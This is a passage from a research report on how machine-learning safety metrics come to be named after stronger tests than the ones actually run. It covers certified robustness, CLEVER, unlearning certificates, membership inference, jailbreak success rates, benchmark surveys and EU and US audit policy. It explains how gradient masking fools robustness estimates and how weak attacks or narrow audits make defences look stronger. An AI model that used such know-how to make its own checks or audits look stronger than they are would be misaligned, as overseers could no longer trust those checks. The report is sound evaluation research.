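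Cullen and colleagues give the more extreme example of a classifier that ignores its input and gives the same answer 75% of the time. It would certify every image even though it would be useless as a classifier.

Cullen and colleagues also warn that certificates can help attackers by showing them where not to search, and suggest sharing certificates only with people who have trusted access to the model. Their broadest worry is "security theater", where a company that believes its model is certifiably safe may neglect other protections, even though the certificate doesn't cover hidden backdoors or theft of the model. This is a prediction about how people will behave, and they call for research on how the way certificates are presented affects users' expectations.

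They consider two replies: that partial protection is still an improvement, and that the research is meant for technical users, who can be expected to know its limits. Cohen and colleagues give a better reply in their original case for certificates, which is that stronger attacks had broken most defences without a proof. No future attack can break a correctly calculated certificate, however narrow it is.

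Both sides can be right, because the guarantee is permanent but covers very little. "49% certified accuracy at a Euclidean radius of 0.5" is accurate and will remain so. Shortening it to "certified robust" is misleading because it omits the percentage, the distance measure and the radius.

### CLEVER, an estimate of a lower bound

Some scores resemble certificates but have no proof behind the final number. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, began with a real guarantee. If "cat" leads every other class, the answer can't change until the lead disappears:

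safe distance = lead of the winning class / steepest rate at which that lead can shrink

Suppose a classifier scores "cat" 3 points above "dog", and that lead can shrink by at most 6 points per unit of distance the input moves. Then no change smaller than 0.5 can switch the label from "cat" to "dog". If there are several rival classes, this distance is calculated for each one, and the certificate uses the smallest.

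The steepest rate is very hard to calculate for a large network, so Weng and colleagues estimated it. To compute their score, CLEVER, they measure the slope at 512,000 random points around an image, in 500 batches. They keep the steepest slope from each batch and fit a statistical curve to these values to estimate the maximum. If the true maximum in the example were 12 and the estimate 6, the score would be 0.5, but the guarantee would extend only to 0.25.

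Weng and colleagues' own tests included images for which the CLEVER score was too high to be a lower bound. If CLEVER were a true lower bound, no attack could succeed with an alteration smaller than the score. On a network called Inception-v3, an attack by Carlini and Wagner succeeded with a smaller alteration for 15% to 25% of the images, depending on which wrong class it aimed for. On two other networks the share was at most 4%. Even for the target with the 25% failure rate, the average score (0.524) was below the attack's average alteration (0.628), so the failures can't be seen from the averages alone. Weng and colleagues reported the failures and said that the differences were fairly small.

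Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". He imagined adding a step that rounds each color value to one of 255 levels. The network would be almost exactly as easy to fool as before, but its output would change in tiny jumps with flat stretches between them. Random samples would almost always land on these stretches, so CLEVER would measure a slope of zero and rate the network as extremely robust. This is a form of gradient masking, which also defeats many attacks.

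CLEVER's theory excludes functions with sudden jumps, but Goodfellow showed that very steep ramps cause the same problem. Rounding errors can flatten a slope without anyone intending it. Goodfellow was most concerned that a user who gets a high score cannot tell whether the model is robust or the estimate is wrong.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that the score is for designers who know how their network works. A designer can replace the rounding step with a smooth approximation when calculating slopes, as Athalye and colleagues did in their attacks. On a large ImageNet network, the average score for the easiest wrong class was 0.142 without a rounding step, 0.102 with coarser colors and 0.115 with image compression, so the masking no longer raised the score.

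This solves the problem for a masking step that the designer knows about. Goodfellow had already allowed for that case, and the reply gives no warning about other cases. The second paper still accurately describes CLEVER as an estimated lower bound, but a reader could easily overlook the word "estimated".

Randomized smoothing and CLEVER both rely on random samples, but only smoothing gives a guarantee. Smoothing estimates a share, and statistical theory limits how far the share in 100,000 random samples is likely to be from the true one, whatever the network looks like. CLEVER estimates a maximum, and any number of samples can miss a steep region if it is small enough.

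### Certified removal of training data

Researchers also use "certified" for unlearning. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, require an unlearned model to be nearly indistinguishable from one retrained without the deleted record. For every set *T* of possible models,

e^(−ε) ≤ P(unlearned model is in *T*) / P(retrained model is in *T*) ≤ e^ε

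When ε is 0, the two distributions are identical. A looser version also allows the condition to fail with a small probability, δ.

How much a certificate guarantees depends on the value of ε. Several of their experiments used ε = 1, which allows one outcome to be up to 2.7 times as likely as the other. In the coin-flip game, an attacker could then guess correctly up to e/(1 + e) of the time, or about 73%. U-LiRA reached at most about 65% against the two best uncertified methods that Hayes and colleagues tested, so a certificate with ε = 1 would not rule out a leak of that size. But the 73% is an upper limit for every record and every attack, and real leaks may be much smaller.

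Guo and colleagues proved their guarantee for linear models with a convex loss. Such a loss has a single lowest point, which retraining always reaches. Their method takes one calculated step toward the lowest point for the remaining data. Even a small leftover error could reveal the deleted record, so they hide the error by adding a random term to the loss during training. The software tracks how much error could have built up and retrains the model when the total exceeds a set limit. On a collection of scene photographs, this allowed more than 10,000 removals before retraining, while accuracy fell from 88.6% to 83.3%.

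The loss of a deep network has many low points, so one step from the current model doesn't show where retraining would have ended up. Guo and colleagues say that their method doesn't support deep networks. Instead, they use a deep network trained on public data to turn each image into a list of features, then train a linear model on those features.

The certificate then covers only the data used to train the linear model. In the scene experiment, the deep network had been trained on a billion Instagram images, and the certificate would not cover a request to remove one of them.

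### Provable unlearning for deep networks

Some new methods, including the one in *Certified Unlearning in Decentralized Federated Learning* (2026), still cover only convex losses. Others extend the proof to deep networks by adding assumptions. *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) uses a step like Guo and colleagues', but its error bound depends on the smallest curvature of the loss at the trained model, which is hard to determine for a large network.

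*Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that needs no assumptions about the loss. The method first limits the overall size of the model's weights, then trains on the retain set, limiting the size of each update and adding random noise to the weights at every step. After enough steps, the noise hides whether the model ever trained on the forget set. Ordinary training on the retain set then repairs some of the damage.

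This certificate instead compares the unlearned model with a retrained model that has gone through the same noisy procedure. A method that replaced every model with random weights would pass perfectly, so the certificate doesn't measure whether the model still works.

The savings were limited. On CIFAR-10, a network with about 20,000 weights reached 50% accuracy after 23 passes through the data, compared with 30 for retraining. For a larger network, Koloskova and colleagues froze the layers trained on public images and unlearned only a small network on top. This reached 60% accuracy on CIFAR-100 in 32 passes instead of 34. They acknowledge that the method becomes harder to use as the number of weights grows.

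In *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, Dolgova and Stich (2026) applied the method to ViT-Tiny, a small image model. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 88% to below 20% and did not recover after 300 more training steps.

They argue that part of the problem is that the guarantee is too strong, because it holds for any starting model, including an untrained one with random weights. If a few certified steps reliably kept a trained model accurate, the same steps would also make an untrained model almost as accurate, which would be a faster way to train from scratch. A certificate of this kind therefore can't guarantee both good accuracy and a large speedup over retraining.

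The method adds noise to one part of the weights at a time and assumes that the original and retrained models start close together. When used to delete one class from CIFAR-10, it reached 83.4% test accuracy in less than a minute, while retraining reached 86.1% in 46 minutes.

The weak point is the assumed distance between the two models, which Dolgova and Stich estimate from ten pairs of training runs. The certificate therefore depends on an estimate, as CLEVER does. Ten pairs have a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of missing a distance that occurs in one pair out of ten. Dolgova and Stich state openly that the guarantee depends on the assumed distance, and they show how to recalculate the guarantee if the estimate later proves too low. A company advertising "certified unlearning" might leave this condition out.

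*The Forgetting-Retention Dilemma* (2026) also uses estimates to calculate the bounds from its proof. For a CIFAR-100 model, it measures properties such as the steepness and curvature of the loss at 100 random settings of the weights. As with CLEVER, the samples may miss the extremes that the proof depends on.

Xiao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Grained Approximate Unlearning with Provable Per-Sample Bounds*, propose a guarantee for the output on each example. They compare the scores an example receives over many unlearning runs with its scores over many retraining runs, and measure how much of the two distributions fails to overlap. A value of zero means the distributions are identical.

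The proof assumes that the scores follow bell curves and that enough of them land in a set range around their target. To calculate the upper bound, Xiao and colleagues also assume that they know the retrained model's scores exactly and that two of the quantities involved are uncorrelated. They get a bound of about 0.10 and describe it as a match for the average gap they measured, which was about 0.11. But a true upper bound can't be lower than the quantity it limits, so either the measurement was slightly too high or at least one assumption didn't hold.

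## What the cases share, where they differ and how common the problem is

The table compares the six cases, and its last column shows which way each metric usually misleads.

| Metric | What a reader would expect | What researchers compute | What is missing | Usual effect of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIA-efficacy, for unlearned image classifiers | A capable attacker looked for traces of the deleted images | The share of deleted images that one simple rule labels "unseen" | A separate rule for each image, and unseen images for comparison | Unlearning looks more complete than it is |
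| Forgetting scores on TOFU and WMDP | The model no longer holds the knowledge | A p-value from fixed questions (TOFU) or accuracy on multiple-choice questions (WMDP) | Evidence that the model matches a retrained one | Unlearning looks more complete than it is |
| Membership scores on WikiMIA | The attack detects training data | How well the attack separates old pages from new ones | Members and non-members from the same source | The attack looks stronger than it is |
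| Robust accuracy | No small alteration changes the answer on this share of images | The share still correct after particular attacks | An attack adapted to the defence | The defence looks stronger than it is |
| Attack success rate | How often an attacker gets harmful help | The share of attempts or requests that a particular judge counts | A shared definition of success, attacker and number of attempts | Either direction |
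| Certified robustness | The classifier is safe from manipulation | A distance within which the answer can't change | Any protection beyond that distance, or proof that the answer is right | The number is sound, but readers apply it too widely |

### Five kinds of shortfall

The most common fault is an attacker weaker than the name implies. MIA-efficacy applies one rule to every image, many early papers on robust accuracy used attacks that masked gradients could stop, and jailbreak tests often reuse prompts that predate the defence. It is often unclear how strong the attacker should have been. Researchers usually introduce unlearning methods without a formal threat model, as Hayes and colleagues point out. Hayes and colleagues therefore took their own assumptions about the attacker from earlier work on membership inference. If a paper never states which attacker its method should stop, testing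 the method with a weak attack doesn't contradict any of the paper's claims.

In other cases, researchers don't compare results with the reference, a retrained model. WMDP never had one, and some papers use TOFU without the one it provides. The formula for MIA-efficacy is the same whether or not a paper also reports the retrained model's score, so a reader who checks only the formula won't notice when that score is missing.

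The success criterion can also become looser. MIA-efficacy, phrase lists for jailbreaks and ROUGE-L all treat the absence of something easy to detect as success, so a model that has broken down can meet any of these criteria. MIA-efficacy counts images as "unseen" because the model's confidence is low, and the model's gibberish contains neither a refusal phrase from the jailbreak lists nor the original answer used for ROUGE-L.

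WikiMIA's flaw is in its data, where the members are older than the non-members. A stronger attack can't fix this and could make it worse, since it might also be better at detecting a text's age.

Certified robustness is the exception among the six cases. Its calculation has not become weaker, so it isn't strictly naming drift. The error arises when people extend the guarantee to things it doesn't cover. Some unlearning certificates are closer to true drift, because an estimate has replaced part of the proof.

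### Limits that later papers left out

Some researchers who introduced these metrics described their limits, but later papers used the metrics without mentioning those limits. Jia and colleagues' warning about high values was easy to overlook because they gave it while discussing errors on the deleted images and only added that the same principle applied to their other metrics.

*Exploring Nonlinear Pathway in Parameter Space for Machine Unlearning* (2025) uses the same formula and says that a higher score "reflects stronger privacy protection". On that reading, an unlearned model that scores 99% protects privacy better than a retrained model that scores 13%, even though the retrained model was never trained on the deleted images.

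Other cases did not begin with a sound test that later papers weakened. WikiMIA had its gap in dates from the start, and attack success rate never had a single agreed definition. Attack success rate is often closer to the jingle fallacy, in which several tests share one name.

### When a weak test still ranks methods correctly

A weak test can still rank methods correctly if it overstates all their scores by similar amounts. Hayes and colleagues found roughly this for unlearning methods. Published evaluations of robust accuracy were less consistent. They overstated Zhang and Xu's defence so much more than Carmon and colleagues' that Zhang and Xu's ranked higher, even though it was weaker.

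The ranking is probably least reliable at the top of a leaderboard. When many teams compete on a weak test, the winner may be a method that happens to exploit the test's weakness, such as a defence that masks its gradients.

Large differences between models are safer to rely on than small ones. In Khan and Hadfield-Menell's comparison of judges, the ranks of the six most stable models had standard deviations of at most 0.78 places, compared with 1.30 to 2.57 for the seven nearer the middle. Someone choosing between two of those seven could easily get a different answer from another benchmark.

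A ranking means even less if the scores depend on an arbitrary setting, as *The Right to be Forgotten in Pruning* found with MIA scores.

### Which way the errors point

Most of the errors make a defence look better than it is, but WikiMIA makes attacks look better, as do judges that count every non-refusal as a jailbreak. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) points out that researchers use membership attacks on unlearned models for two opposite purposes. Those evaluating an unlearning method prefer the attack to fail, while an actual attacker wants a higher success rate.

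In these six cases, the error usually favors whatever the paper proposes. Papers on defences tended to use attacks that were too weak, and papers on attacks tended to use benchmarks or judges that were too generous. Even some critics of unlearning fit the pattern, since their tests may have put the answers back into the model. This can happen without dishonesty, because people tend to look harder for a mistake when a result disappoints them.

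One exception is U-LiRA, which missed some leaks that its designers would have wanted to find. The cases in this report are well known partly because somebody found a fault in them, so we can't tell from them how strong the tendency is in general.

### Shared labels in 195 safety benchmarks

Nobody has counted how often researchers name a safety metric after a stronger test than the one they run. Several recent surveys measure a broader problem, in which benchmarks use a label inconsistently or without evidence that the label fits.

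*AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogues 195 AI safety benchmarks released between 2018 and 2026. It has a separate entry for each metric, including its formula and any departure from standard usage. Solanke calls it a "metric collision" when one label covers different judges, threat models or ways of combining results.

The paper lists 15 families of name collisions and rates how misleading it would be to compare metrics by name alone. Five get the highest rating: attack success, safety scores, refusal rates, bias scores and composite scores. A few of the 15 involve the reverse problem, where one benchmark reports closely related results under several names.

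| Label | Some of the things it can measure |
|---|---|
| Attack success | All successful jailbreaks; successes counted once per strategy; the severity of successful attacks |
| Robustness | Safety that remains under attack; improvement over a baseline; how well refusals hold up |
| Refusal or compliance | Refusing harmful requests; refusing safe ones; declining to answer when unsure; following medical ethics |
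| Safety score | Withholding forbidden information; safety tailored to individual students; a weighted score for medical safety |

Solanke also describes "standards drift", where a metric looks like a standard one but has a different target, judge or success criterion. This is close to naming drift, but Solanke doesn't establish whether the changed version is weaker. Some collisions seem fairly harmless. "Accuracy" gets the second-highest rating because it can refer to performance on factual questions in one benchmark and on content moderation in another, yet few readers would expect those two figures to be comparable.

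The ratings rest on judgment, and Solanke concedes that a systematic count of repeated labels and their different meanings would strengthen the argument. The paper shows that collisions occur in many kinds of metric, but not what share of the 195 benchmarks they affect.

### Whether benchmarks with the same label agree

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested benchmark labels directly in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They grouped the benchmarks by concept, such as bias, refusal or reasoning, and checked whether those in the same group ranked the models alike. They set aside four benchmarks on which the models scored too similarly and four whose results depended on answer formatting, leaving 48.

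Benchmarks for the same capability, such as reasoning, generally agreed with each other, but benchmarks for refusal, bias and unsafe content detection often didn't. Many of those pairs had correlations near or below zero.

A second analysis gave a similar result. For each pair of benchmarks, the researchers predicted individual answers both from one shared ability per model and from a separate ability for each benchmark. Using separate abilities raised the AUC by 0.012 on average for pairs with the same capability label and by 0.032 for pairs with the same safety label. The safety benchmarks therefore had less in common than their labels implied.

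Sharing a format predicted agreement between two benchmarks' rankings more strongly than sharing a concept did. A regression compared three formats: multiple choice, free responses scored by exact match, and free responses scored by a language model. The coefficient was 0.275 for sharing a format and 0.138 for sharing a concept. For example, the rankings from a multiple-choice test of refusal resembled those from other multiple-choice tests more than those from free-response tests of refusal.

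A benchmark can also measure something other than what it is named for. BBQ is often the only bias test that companies report for new commercial models. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because of a stereotype, or because it reasons badly. On average, BBQ's accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15.

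The study also found that models better at refusing harmful requests tended to do worse on tests of over-refusal, which check whether a model also refuses safe ones. Someone who mistook one kind of "refusal rate" for the other could therefore rank the models largely backwards.

Weak agreement doesn't prove that a benchmark is bad, because Desai and colleagues had to assign the concepts themselves, often from vague descriptions, and a concept such as bias may have several parts that don't correlate with each other.

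Khan and Hadfield-Menell found a similar mixture in their smaller study. They compared how closely different benchmarks agreed about the same harm with how closely one benchmark's rankings agreed across different harms. Agreement about the same harm was higher in only four of ten categories. Benchmarks agreed fairly well about fraud and adult content, but not about privacy, political campaigning or hate.

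### An audit of HELM Safety

Averaging can hide this kind of disagreement in a single score. HELM Safety, a leaderboard from Stanford University, averages each model's results on five benchmarks. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examines whether those results measure one underlying tendency to refuse harmful requests.

Four of the five benchmarks could plausibly measure this. Three had average pass rates between 92% and 94%, so they could barely distinguish between the models. The fourth, HarmBench, had a pass rate of 67%, and the analysis covers 81 models' results on 398 of its requests.

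The researchers hid a fifth of the results and predicted them from the rest. The best formula with a single refusal ability gave the actual outcomes a typical probability (a geometric mean) of about 72%. A formula with separate abilities for direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario and requests for copyrighted text reached about 77%. The copyright requests stood out most, probably because reproducing a text depends on whether the model has memorized it. But even without those requests, separate abilities gave better predictions than a single one.

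HarmBench's average can therefore hide large differences between models. Suppose model A passes all 100 copyright requests and 168 of the other 298, while model B passes 30 copyright requests and 238 of the others. Both score 67%, but on the non-copyright requests A passes 56% and B passes 80%.

The audit is limited because many of the 81 models share a developer, so they are not independent examples. Another limit is that "harmful refusal" is the auditors' own term for what the score might measure, and HELM's developers never explicitly proposed it.

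The results apply only to HELM's version of HarmBench, which keeps the benchmark's name but uses two language models as judges instead of HarmBench's original classifier. Of the examples in these surveys, this may be the closest to naming drift. Stewart and colleagues didn't compare the two ways of grading, so it isn't clear whether HELM's is weaker.

### Two reviews of how researchers build benchmarks

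In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from six leading conferences. They searched about 46,000 papers by keyword, used a language model to narrow the results to 522, and had 29 experts choose and assess the final set.

Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions concerned contested ideas such as harmlessness. Only 53.4% of papers gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so some reported differences between models could be due to chance.

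Reviewers assessed 46 of the papers twice. Their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the percentages are approximate, even though they are reported to a decimal place. The review left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and only 8.1% of those it included were about alignment.

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and compared them with established practice in safety engineering:

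- 81% tested only for known risks that the designers had defined in advance.
- 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass-fail rates, which ignore how serious a failure is.
- 38% based their definitions or measures on an established framework, regulation or social standard.
- 34% stated which risks they left out.

Yu and colleagues describe many safety scores as proxies for proxies. Designers turn an abstract idea such as safety into a set of prompts, then turn the responses into a number. A toxicity score that falls from 0.48 to 0.23 doesn't necessarily mean users experience half as much harm. The researchers coded the benchmarks by hand and call their counts "indicative trends" rather than precise measurements.

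### Why the frequency of naming drift is unknown

A benchmark can do badly in any of these surveys without being named after a stronger test than it runs. For example, Yu and colleagues found that 89% of safety benchmarks use fixed data, but this would be naming drift only if researchers presented the results as those of an adaptive attack. A vague definition of harmlessness is also a fault, but the word may never have referred to a stricter test.

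The two reviews also concentrate on papers that introduce benchmarks, and Bean and colleagues excluded papers that only repackaged existing ones. Drift often happens later, when other researchers reuse a metric. Bean and colleagues considered only language-model benchmarks, so their review doesn't cover the three cases that involve image classifiers.

Studies of single metrics come closest to measuring how common the problem is. In one, the robust accuracy of 13 of 49 models fell by more than 10 points under AutoAttack, and in another, seven of nine early defences had masked gradients. These studies count different faults in small samples, so an average of their results would mean little.

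To measure properly how common the problem is, someone would need to randomly sample papers that report a named test and compare the code behind each result with the test's original definition. Where the two differed, they would also need to run the stronger version, which for a membership attack could mean training dozens of shadow models per paper.

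## How readers, reviewers and policymakers are misled

Most people who rely on a paper's result never see its method section, where a close reader can usually work out how strong the test was. They read an abstract, another researcher's one-line summary or a company's statement that it has complied with a rule, and each of these leaves out details of the test.

### One percentage and its missing qualifications

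No published work seems to trace a single safety score all the way from a method section to a policy document. A shorter chain begins with Bean and colleagues' review of 445 language-model benchmarks, which *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) cites in an argument about power in AI research.

| Step | What a reader finds there | What has dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Experts judged each paper. On 46 papers that two people assessed, their agreement was 0.52, where 1 is perfect | Nothing yet |
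| Result | 53.4% of papers gave evidence of validity | The reviewers' limited agreement |
| Citation | "A bit less than half" reported no validation | The sample, which came from six conferences and was only 8.1% about alignment |
| Conclusion | The lack of validity, or of evidence for it, makes many benchmarks "largely useless" | The difference between a check that failed and one that nobody reported |

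Branford and Kraft restate the figure correctly, since 46.6% is a bit less than half. Their next sentence changes the meaning, because a benchmark can be sound even if its designers published no evidence for it. Their use of the review is a mild example of something they describe later in the paper, that benchmark results "circulate far beyond the conditions under which they are produced".

Descriptions of a law can also be stronger than the law itself. Article 15 of the EU AI Act tells the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks for the accuracy and robustness of high-risk AI systems. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) expect benchmarks to play a significant role in complying with the Act's accuracy and robustness requirements. Branford and Kraft write that the Act "requires the benchmarking" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity,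 and that this determines whether a company may put a model on the market. A buyer who believed that would probably assume that any "robustness" score on a product met a legal standard, although the Act doesn't specify a benchmark.

This process usually preserves a test's name but omits the details a reader would need to judge how strong the test is. For example, a later paper left out Jia and colleagues' warning about high MIA-efficacy scores.

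### Why reviewers accept the weaker test

A reviewer of a paper on a new defence will want to know whether the researchers attacked it, and a table row labeled "MIA" or "PGD" appears to show that they did. To judge how good the attack was, the reviewer would have to know how people normally run it and perhaps read the code, as Tramèr and colleagues had to do before they understood the evaluation of mixup inference.

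Asking for a stronger test can also seem unreasonable. For an unlearning paper, it could mean training dozens or hundreds of extra models, often within the week or two that a conference allows for replies. A small university group may not have enough computing power for that.

Researchers who run the stronger test may be at a disadvantage. Suppose an older unlearning method has a published attack accuracy of 55%, measured with a weak attack, and would score 65% under a strong one. A new method that scores 60% under the strong attack leaks less, but it looks worse in a table that copies the old method's published 55%. For a fair comparison, its designers must either run the strong attack on the old method or run the weak attack on their own, and the second option takes less work.

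Branford and Kraft point out that success on a familiar benchmark brings citations, downloads and institutional trust. They argue that harm can result from choices that are each defensible. A reviewer who accepts the usual test makes such a choice. It is fair to the researchers, who did what everyone else in their field does, but it also makes the test harder to replace.

Critics have described such problems for years. Eriksson and colleagues cite a 2021 survey that found "surprisingly consistent critique" of benchmarks across several fields. The criticisms included that researchers implement the same metrics in slightly different ways and compare their results with inadequate baselines. Eriksson and colleagues' own review of about 100 papers did not automatically include those proposing new benchmarks, because many of these hardly discuss the assumptions behind benchmark testing.

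Review forms do little to help. Authors submitting to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, complete a checklist on whether the abstract's claims match the paper's contributions and whether the paper discusses its limitations. No question covers whether a named attack follows its original definition. If a whole field uses "MIA" for a single threshold, an author can answer every question honestly and still mislead outsiders. A more specific checklist has risks too, because researchers may treat passing it as sufficient, as they came to do with the five warning signs of gradient masking.

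There is little direct evidence about how reviewers reason. Reviewers accepted all 13 papers whose defences Tramèr and colleagues broke, but the acceptances don't show whether the name of an attack persuaded them, or whether they noticed a weakness and accepted the paper for other reasons.

### Membership inference as evidence of anonymity

European privacy regulators now treat resistance to membership inference as part of the evidence that a model is anonymous. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy authorities, adopted an opinion on AI models on December 17, 2024, at the Irish authority's request, according to Hunton's *EDPB Publishes Opinion on Processing of Personal Data*. Anonymity matters because the GDPR, the EU's main privacy law, applies only to personal data. For a model to count as anonymous, according to slides by the board's secretariat,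 EDPB (2025), it must be very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data directly from the model or obtain such data by querying it.

*Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) lists "state of the art resistance to attacks" among the things a company can try to show. *How anonymous is your AI model* (2024), a summary by the law firm Fox Rothschild, advises companies to test sufficiently against "widely known, state-of-the-art attacks", such as membership inference and attempts to make the model repeat its training data. The opinion names the attack but doesn't set a metric, false-positive rate or passing score.

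Suppose a company runs the simple LOSS attack and reports an accuracy barely above 50%. A strict authority could reject the result because the attack, though widely known, is no longer state of the art, but an authority that only checked for the words "membership inference" might accept it. Even with a strong attack, a low average accuracy could hide a few people who are hardly anonymous because the attack identifies them with certainty.

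The board anticipated part of this problem when it wrote that passing tests against well-known attacks is evidence of resistance to those attacks only. Fox Rothschild's list omits that caveat from its entry on testing. The corresponding item in the EDPB's slides also omits the words "state-of-the-art" and refers only to testing and resistance against a list of attacks.

A legal commentary, *The EDPB Releases an Opinion on AI Model Development and Deployment*, goes further from the original and gives membership inference as an example of how someone might extract personal data. But a membership attack doesn't recover records that the attacker has never seen, so a company that tested only for membership would have little evidence on extraction. The commentary also notes that the board left much of the interpretation to national authorities, which may apply the opinion differently. One authority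 could therefore accept a weak score that another would reject.

### Adversarial testing in the EU AI Act

Article 55 of the AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones. Their providers must evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" and must conduct and document adversarial testing. The Act doesn't define adversarial testing. An annex on documentation gives red teaming as an example, but that term can now also mean a fixed list of prompts, so the example does little to clarify what testing is required.

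It is also unclear which standardised protocols a provider should use. Eriksson and colleagues, who work at the European Commission's research centre but wrote in their own names, call benchmarks a "highly heterogenous and far from standardised set of techniques". A provider could run several hundred old jailbreak prompts, document the results and describe this as adversarial testing. The regulator would then have to argue that the prompts didn't reflect the state of the art.

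The Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025 that providers can use to show compliance, is more demanding. It lists benchmarks and red teaming side by side as examples of evaluation methods, but it also calls for open-ended testing and for evaluators to try as hard as a realistic attacker would to bring out dangerous abilities. A prompt list written before the model existed would probably meet neither requirement.

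The code still allows very different success rates to be reported under one name, because it doesn't set the number of attempts per request or an acceptable error rate for the judge.

### External auditors under the White House accord

American policy has relied mostly on voluntary promises. In the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), companies agreed to internal and external "red-teaming" in areas including misuse. The commitments named a kind of test but, as Fortune (2023) reported that July, didn't specify who would audit the technology. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, 2025) lists underspecified commitments among the problems policymakers should fix.

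The White House accord of September 29, 2026 has almost the opposite gap, because it calls for an auditor but doesn't name a test. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
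- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same thing
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, although President Trump called it morally binding. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates that the six companies agreed on in December. By December 31 each must hire an external auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a timeline for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. A company could therefore hire its auditor before it has written the standards that the auditor will presumably check. The auditors have no date to finish by, so a company can meet the December 31 deadline by signing a contract, whatever tests the contract covers.

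A weak test would easily satisfy the accord's wording. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to assess a company, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigor. She describes an evaluator who agrees to a narrow scope and issues a favorable report, which customers then mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but the definitions are missing regardless of her motives.

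Companies can choose to do more. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic wants evaluators who understand how evaluations can go wrong and who own no shares in the company they assess. The accord doesn't bind the other five companies to these criteria.

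More than 100 researchers and other specialists had asked for something similar 11 days before the signing. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) calls for evaluators to be open about their methods, findings and access. With that information, a reader could at least tell whether "external evaluation" meant a determined attack or a short list of prompts.

### Specialists and regulators who can ask for more

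Specialists often know what a label means in their own field. An unlearning researcher who sees "MIA" (membership inference attack) in a table will probably expect the score that takes little compute. Writing out the full procedure in every column heading would also make tables unreadable. Regulators don't have to accept a label, because the AI Act's annex calls for a detailed description of adversarial testing and privacy authorities can ask a company how it attacked its model.

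Loose legal wording also has an advantage, because a standard such as "state of the art" becomes stricter as attacks improve. If lawmakers in 2018 had required robustness against ten steps of PGD, companies could still comply by withstanding an attack that researchers have long known to be too weak. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, so the need for flexibility is probably greater now.

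This is a good defence of the legal texts, provided that regulators have staff who can recognize a weak attack. It works less well for research papers, because the reviewers who accepted the 13 broken defences and the researchers who read a higher MIA-efficacy as better privacy were presumably specialists. Customers and journalists usually can't demand the method.

### Documented mistakes and plausible ones

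The clearest documented mistakes are within research. Reviewers accepted defences that soon failed, and a weak defence ranked above a much stronger one in published figures. Other researchers may have wasted time building on the weaker method, though nobody appears to have measured this.

There is no well-documented case of a regulator, court or company making a bad decision because a metric was named after a stronger test. Branford and Kraft describe a fairly close case. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said that the results for its Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Readers who thought the scores described one model were misinformed, but by his account the team did this deliberately, not through naming drift. Branford and Kraft don't identify anyone who bought or approved the wrong system as a result.

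The lack of cases is only weak reassurance. The accord's deadline for hiring auditors has not passed yet, and the tests behind a company's claim of anonymity may never become public. A mistaken pass is also hard to notice, because the leak stays hidden until somebody runs a better attack.

A privacy authority could plausibly accept a threshold attack as proof that a model is anonymous. The company could then treat the model as outside the GDPR, and people whose records the model had memorized would find it harder to have them removed. Those people might never learn that the test was too weak to detect their records.

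## Reporting rules that would keep names and tests together

A privacy authority can ask for a better test only if it notices that the one it received is weak. Researchers have proposed several ways to make weak tests easier to spot. Some need only a more accurate name or an extra sentence in a caption, while others need more training runs or a shared archive that somebody has to maintain.

### Names that describe the computation

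Hayes and colleagues use "U-MIA" for a membership inference attack on an unlearned model. An ordinary membership inference attack looks for signs that a model trained on an example, while a U-MIA looks for signs that the model trained on the example and then unlearned it. They also divide these attacks into "population" and "per-example" ones. Changing the heading in "MIA: 0.99" to "population U-MIA" would have required no extra testing and would have shown readers that the attack used one rule for every image.

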